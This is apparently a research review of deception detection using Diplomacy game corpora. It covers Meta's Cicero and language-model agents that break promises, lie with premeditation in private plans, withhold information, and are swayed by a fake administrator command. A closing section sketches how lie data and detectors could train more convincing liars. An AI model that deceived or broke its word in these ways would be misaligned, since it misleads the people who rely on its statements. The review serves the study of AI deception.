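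A detector that flagged every statement as deceptive would have an F1 score of 0.89 on Box of Lies, where 80% of the statements are deceptive, and about 0.10 on Diplomacy. F1, like precision, depends on how common lies are, so raw F1 scores mostly can't be compared across collections.

Shahriar, Mukherjee and Gnawali (2021) were more optimistic about transfer, but they studied other kinds of deception. *A Domain-Independent Holistic Approach to Deception Detection* reported an overall accuracy of 93.42% across fake news, Twitter rumours and spam emails, and suggested that deceptive writing may have a universal pattern. High accuracy across several domains doesn't by itself show that a model would work on a domain missing from its training data.

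The labels in this research also differ from those in Diplomacy. *Deception Detection with Feature-Augmentation by soft Domain Transfer* (2023) uses phishing emails, tweets sorted into rumours and non-rumours, and news statements rated on a six-step scale from true to "Pants on Fire". Someone who passes on a false rumour may believe it, and the 2020 corpus would count such a message as honest.

*When Lies Are Mostly Truthful* (2025) comes closer to Diplomacy, where a long message may contain one lie among several truths. It used a language model that other researchers had trained on 2,500 opinions, 5,506 memories and 1,640 statements of intention. The model was 79.31% accurate on that data, and the paper applied it without further training to statements with lies embedded in them. Diplomacy researchers could run the same kind of test on the 2020 corpus. The statements of intention would be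 especially relevant, because a promise of support is also a claim about what the speaker plans to do.

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) proposes training one model on all the available deception collections, then adapting it to particular uses. This might help with Diplomacy, where there are few lies to learn from. But if the collections share no cues to deception, as the comparison in UNIDECOR suggests, training on more of them won't help.

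### From a board game to fraud and everyday lies

Diplomacy players accept lying as part of the game, and a liar risks little beyond a worse position and perhaps a bad reputation among other players. Fraudsters deceive people who have not agreed to be lied to, and may go to prison for it. One psychological theory holds that liars hedge or distance themselves from their words because they fear the consequences. If that is right, Diplomacy players have less reason than fraudsters to do so.

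Higher stakes could make real-world lies easier to detect than Diplomacy lies. Velutharambath and colleagues review research finding that signs of deception are more pronounced in high-stakes, face-to-face encounters and subtler in low-stakes writing. But much fraud is written, and a fraudster can send a practised script to thousands of strangers, so I wouldn't expect high stakes alone to expose it.

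Diplomacy players lie to win, usually at the listener's expense, whereas many everyday lies are meant to spare someone's feelings. Phishing is also selfish, but a phishing email is often a single message from a stranger. A romance scam is more like a Diplomacy alliance, because the scammer gains the victim's trust over weeks before asking for money.

The biggest obstacle to using detectors like CTRL-D outside Diplomacy may be their reliance on the game's shared rules. All players see the same board and choose from a limited list of possible orders, and Cicero can estimate the value of each order. Nobody has a comparable value function for an offer of a cheap flat or a business partnership. Wongkamjan and colleagues say that applying their method to open-ended scams remains challenging, and suggest trying it first on Avalon, a game of hidden loyalties in which players propose teams.

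Peskov and colleagues left most of the board out of their models to keep the work general. But their classifiers still learned from words like "Budapest" and "Sevastopol", which don't help in judging an email from a bank. Nearly all the players also spoke English as their primary language. Velutharambath and colleagues cite evidence that honest people writing in a second language may give simpler, less detailed accounts that resemble deceptive ones. A detector trained on native speakers might therefore label these writers' honest messages as lies too often.

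Peskov and colleagues defend Diplomacy as a low-risk place to start, and say that collecting lies from it costs less than paying people to invent them. They hope tools that make people more discerning in a low-stakes game will lead to tools for judging health information, suspicious emails and breaking news.

It makes sense to test warnings on Diplomacy players before testing them on fraud victims, because a false alarm could lose a player an ally in a game but could lose someone else a job or a friendship. That is no reason to expect a detector trained on the game to work outside it. Velutharambath and Klinger consider it unethical to use such systems to profile individuals, even if the systems become almost perfectly accurate.

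## What have these corpora shown about deception and persuasion by machines?

In their 2024 study of Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent, Wongkamjan and colleagues used messages from human games to train a program that extracts promises and suggestions, then ran it on games between people and Cicero. Cicero won most of the games, but it broke fewer commitments per message than people did and persuaded people about half as often. In a later study, language models playing Diplomacy broke between a third and a half of their promises. We can't tell from either result whether the machines ever planned to keep their word.

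### Turning messages into orders

A program has to identify the order a promise refers to before it can check whether the player kept it, and players rarely spell the order out. England might write "I will support you there" and leave Germany to work out the fleet and the province from the map.

Annotators wrote out logical forms for 8,878 utterances from human games, using the map and the names of both players. About half (4,412), such as "Lemme think about your idea", contained no plan for any unit. Only 598 contained all the necessary information. Another 3,306 left out details such as a unit's type, location or country, and in 562 the player agreed without saying to what.

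Wongkamjan and colleagues used these examples to train a parser to produce the logical forms automatically. They tested it on sentences from separate games and scored how closely its output matched the annotators', with 100 as a perfect match. A parser trained on general English scored 22.8. Training on Diplomacy messages raised the score to 61.9, and adding each message's sender and recipient and replacing pronouns and abbreviations with full names raised it to 66.6. The parser learned to identify what messages propose, not whether they are lies, so its training didn't use the players' truth labels.

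### Two tests on one exchange

The researchers then compared the parser's output with two sets of orders, the ones each player had planned before the talks and the ones they finally gave. Let a be an action in a message:

- Broken commitment: the sender promises a, but a is not in the sender's final orders.
- Persuasion: the sender suggests a, and a is in the receiver's final orders but was not in the receiver's original plan.

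Agreeing to someone else's proposal counts as a promise.

In the study's main example, Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak and plans to sail to the North Sea. England suggests Sweden instead, as a step towards taking St Petersburg from Russia, and promises support from its fleet in Norway. Germany agrees. The results then depend on what Germany had planned and what it does:

| Germany's plan before the talks | Germany's final order | Did Germany break a commitment? | Did England persuade Germany? |
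|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea | Sweden | No | Yes |
| North Sea | Norway, attacking England | Yes | No |
| North Sea | Denmark, to defend against France | Yes | No |
| Sweden | Sweden | No | No |

England's promise is checked separately. England has broken it if the fleet in Norway does anything except support Germany's move, even if Germany takes Sweden without help.

In the third row, Germany may have meant to keep its word until France threatened it. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as deception because England still believes something false and may waste its support. Germany's message would not be a lie under the definition used for the 2020 corpus.

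The persuasion test can't show what changed Germany's mind. England would get the credit even if Germany went to Sweden because of a warning from Denmark's other neighbours or a second look at the map. In the last row, England gets no credit, even if its offer stopped Germany from abandoning the plan.

### How often did people and Cicero break their word?

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate | Successful attempts to persuade |
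|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% | 7.0% |

Each copy of Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per game and each person about 1.4, which is nearly the same number. Per message, people broke commitments to each other at twice the rate that Cicero broke commitments to them, mostly because each copy of Cicero sent about 205 messages a game and each person about 107. Cicero also tended to finish with more supply centres, so it had more units to make promises about. A rate per promise would be the fairest comparison, but Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report how many promises each side made.

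The detector also makes many mistakes. In a check of 4,792 messages, experts judged 28 deceptive. The detector caught 20 of these (71% recall) and wrongly flagged 19 others (51% precision). With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 51% to 87% for recall and 35% to 68% for precision.

Some of the false alarms came from the parser. When Italy told Turkey "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged", the parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia. It also sometimes output a made-up move when a player just answered "Sure".

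These errors could make the gap between people and Cicero look too small or too large. The detector wrongly flagged 19 of the 4,764 messages that experts considered honest, or 0.4%. If that rate and the recall of 0.71 apply equally to everyone, the true rate of broken commitments is

(observed rate − 0.004) ÷ (0.71 − 0.004).

This gives about 1.6% for people writing to people and 0.5% for Cicero writing to people, a wider gap than the published one. But the detector may make more errors parsing people's messages than Cicero's. If people wrote about a quarter of the checked messages, as they did in the whole corpus, and all 19 false alarms were in people's messages, these errors alone could explain why people's rate was higher. Separate error rates for people and Cicero would show whether they do.

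The recall of 0.71 applies only to deception that experts could see by comparing messages with moves. People marked 318 of their own messages in these games as lies, but the detector flagged only 98 of their messages, so its recall on those lies was at most 31%. It can't detect a false offer of friendship, such as when a human playing Italy told Cicero, playing Turkey, that they were open to an alliance against Austria. It also uses only one earlier message as context, so it misses agreements that develop over a long conversation.

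### Why was Cicero less persuasive?

People and Cicero both tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages. When the receiver was human, 21.1% of people's attempts succeeded, compared with 10.9% of Cicero's. This difference is probably too large to be due to chance, since the rates imply roughly 180 attempts between people and 560 by Cicero. The detector is more reliable for persuasion, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72.

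This result may reflect who the players thought was writing as well as what Cicero wrote. Players suspected Cicero's messages more often than messages from humans, so a good suggestion might have failed because they thought it came from a computer.

Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, blamed Cicero's messages. He told Lee in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* that Cicero repeats things Diplomacy players have said before and that its messages are "not reflective of what it's actually doing". The second claim is hard to reconcile with Cicero's low rate of broken commitments, unless many of its messages were too vague to count as promises.

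Cicero was also hard to persuade. Only 8.6% of people's attempts succeeded, less than half their success rate with each other.

Another experiment suggests that Cicero doesn't need to persuade anyone to win. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. In some games these three wrote normally, in others only their messages about moves got through, and in the rest their messages were replaced with random ones from old games. The better of the first two conditions gained a player about 0.2 supply centres over random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres. But copies of Cicero rarely change their plans in response to messages, so this experiment doesn't show that talking is useless against people.

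### Did people lie more to Cicero?

People marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues think people lied more to Cicero because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge. According to Lee, people lied more once they recognised Cicero as an AI, but the paper reports only totals, so it doesn't show whether the lying increased after that point.

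Broken commitments don't show the same pattern. People broke slightly fewer of them per message with Cicero than with each other, although the difference could be chance. People may have lied to Cicero mostly about things the detector can't check, such as friendship. They may also have been more willing to call a message a lie when it couldn't hurt anyone's feelings.

### Promises made by language models

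Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets language models play the whole game without special training. They tracked the promises that four models made, each playing France in eight games against weaker models.

One copy of GPT-4o read France's messages and picked out a promise, choosing the one it was most confident about if there were several. A second copy compared that promise with France's next orders. Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two in between. The rates varied a good deal with the type of promise:

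| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

These figures are shares of promises and Cicero's 0.76% is a share of messages, so the difference between them doesn't show that language models are far less honest than Cicero.

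Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand how much a promise restricts them, keeping the easy ones and breaking those that limit their freedom. But a model that forgot its promises would produce a similar pattern, because it could keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas keeping a promise of support requires one particular order out of many. Some apparent betrayals may also have been mistakes. Between 6% and 14% of all orders were invalid, and support orders were invalid especially often. If the model couldn't correct an invalid order, the software replaced it with a hold.

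The check on the judges is also weak. Three judges agreed 84% of the time on 50 messages, but all three were GPT-4o with different amounts of randomness. Their agreement shows that GPT-4o is fairly consistent, but it doesn't show whether its judgments are correct.

The same researchers tested persuasion in a position where all six other players regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey which method to use, and counted a success when another player's model stopped calling Turkey an enemy. Lying worked 11% of the time, while appeals to reason, fairness or empathy had little effect. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey worked 31% of the time. Mistral Small played all the targets, so other models might respond differently. The test also measured only what the targets said about Turkey, whereas the Cicero study counted persuasion only when the recipient changed an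 order.

### Did Cicero intend to deceive anyone?

The 2020 corpus records what senders said about their own intentions, but Cicero didn't label its messages. The team behind Cicero, posting as MetaAI_Official in a Reddit Q&A, wrote that the agent bases its messages on plans for itself and its partners. The team said that Cicero may later choose different moves, but that it "does not intentionally lie".

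In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disagree. They describe a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. Cicero then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there, and told Germany that they were ready to attack. They argue that Cicero planned the betrayal before it made the promise, so it can't have just changed its plans afterward. In another case, after a ten-minute outage, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

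The second message was certainly false, but it doesn't show planning, since a language model trained on human conversations could produce the excuse just because people often write such things. The North Sea example is stronger evidence of planning, but Cicero may have switched back and forth between different plans when writing to England and Germany. Researchers could check this by comparing each message with the moves Cicero based it on. The human–Cicero corpus contains those moves, but Wongkamjan and colleagues used them only to test for persuasion.

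Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than truth, which avoids the question of what Cicero believed. That question may not matter to an ally who loses a province, but it matters to anyone trying to prevent another betrayal. If Cicero changes plans after making promises, it could warn its allies of the change, but that wouldn't help if it made the promises to mislead them.

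Selected examples also can't show how common such behaviour is. Cicero may have deceived people deliberately in a few games and still broken fewer commitments per message than human players.

### Comparing private plans with public messages

Newer studies ask language models to write down a plan before they speak. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents played simple economic games over ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, and then chose an action. The researchers called a broken announcement premeditated if the agent's private plan already differed from it.

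In the games where models broke their word most often, more than 90% of the breaches were premeditated. But no model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in one game but did so 61.9% of the time in another, and Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%.

Agents sometimes broke their word without hurting anyone. In one game they split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each agent to order an expensive meal. Groups of Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They broke their word 98.4% of the time, and all of them did better than if they had ordered what they announced.

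The set-up may have encouraged premeditation. The prompt asked each agent separately what it planned to do and what it would say, so an agent could infer that the answers might differ. A follow-up, *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues), put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where they gathered resources and talked freely, and the prompts did not mention deception. Impulsive deception was about four times as common as premeditated deception among agents with shared goals, but the ratio was reversed among competitors.

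In 61–93% of the premeditated rounds, the agents sent no deceptive message and withheld information instead. The Diplomacy corpora would miss this kind of deception because players label only the messages they send.

Some models break promises without mentioning it. In Shi, Zhang and Jin (2026), *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, nine models departed from an announced action in about 56.6% of scenarios. Another language model read their reasoning and, for most of the models, found no sign that they recognised this as breaking a promise. But the researchers, not the models, chose the announcements.

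In other cases a model's private notes describe the lie openly. *Four Bridges* (2026) tests agents in a game where one of them learns which room is deadly. Grok 4.6 wrote privately, "I will keep pretending I don't know", then told the others that it had received no tip. Claude Opus 5 first wrote that it shouldn't reveal its information, but later revealed it to build trust. Researchers who read only its first note would have wrongly predicted deception.

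A model's private plan is better evidence of intent than a broken promise alone, but it isn't conclusive. Shi and colleagues warn that the model generates the plan as text, which may not reflect the process that produces its actions. Human players' labels have a similar weakness because they are self-reports that nobody else can check.

### Teaching models to negotiate like people

Li and colleagues used human games to study what successful negotiators write and to make models write more like them. After a language model labelled the WebDiplomacy messages for eight tactics, they compared the labels with how many supply centres each player gained in a year. All eight tactics correlated with larger gains, from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. The correlation for building rapport was 0.20.

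This doesn't show that the tactics caused the gains, because players who wrote more used more of every tactic and may also have been more committed or had better positions. Predictions from the labels of whether a player would gain centres were about 61% accurate, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common outcome.

Li and colleagues then had three language models reply to messages from 1,000 negotiation phases. All three used a different mix of tactics from people. Training them on 18,420 human messages from phases in which the player gained supply centres brought their style closer to people's, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. The researchers didn't test whether the retrained models played better.

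They also didn't remove lies from the training messages, which have no truth labels. A player who gains a supply centre may have done so by deceiving an ally, so training on messages that came before a gain could teach a model to succeed by lying as well as by cooperating. The paper warns that the messages may contain bias and abuse, but doesn't mention deception as a risk.

### Could data about lies train better liars?

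Training a model to lie convincingly would be easier with the 2020 corpus than with unlabelled games, because the corpus records which lies the receivers believed. Someone could train a model on those lies alone. A lie detector might be more useful to them than the examples, because they could have a model write many versions of a lie, keep those the detector classified as honest, and train the model to write more like them.

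Wongkamjan and colleagues respond to this concern in their 2024 paper, saying that studying deception helps people understand what AI can do, and that the abilities they found "do not significantly risk society". The second claim may be fair for Cicero, which was less persuasive than people, but it is weak evidence about later models. May told Lee that the aim is to protect people from bad actors, for example with an assistant that helps them decide whom to trust online. But the CTRL-D paper acknowledges that a deceptive system could learn from the same work.

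Shi and colleagues accept that others could use their method to train more deceptive agents, but they consider the added risk low because current models already plan deception without such training. In the published version of their paper, Duffy and colleagues also acknowledge possible misuse and say their software can be used to test defences.

The argument that models can already deceive is persuasive when applied to a small collection of board-game lies, but weaker when applied to methods that reward or refine deception. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that revised their own strategies often chose to deceive without being steered towards it. When the researchers did steer the process towards deception, the agents shifted from choosing to lie to improving their lies.

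A model that learned to lie from Diplomacy might also lie to people who have not agreed to play a game. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* argues that the ethics of a lie in negotiation depend on whether the situation invites trust, which varies between cultures. The 2020 corpus contains no examples of unacceptable lies, because the rules of Diplomacy always allow lying.

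The same labels could help developers remove lies from training data. Meta tried to make Cicero honest by training it on a "truthful" subset of human messages, according to Park and colleagues, but Cicero still made promises it didn't keep.
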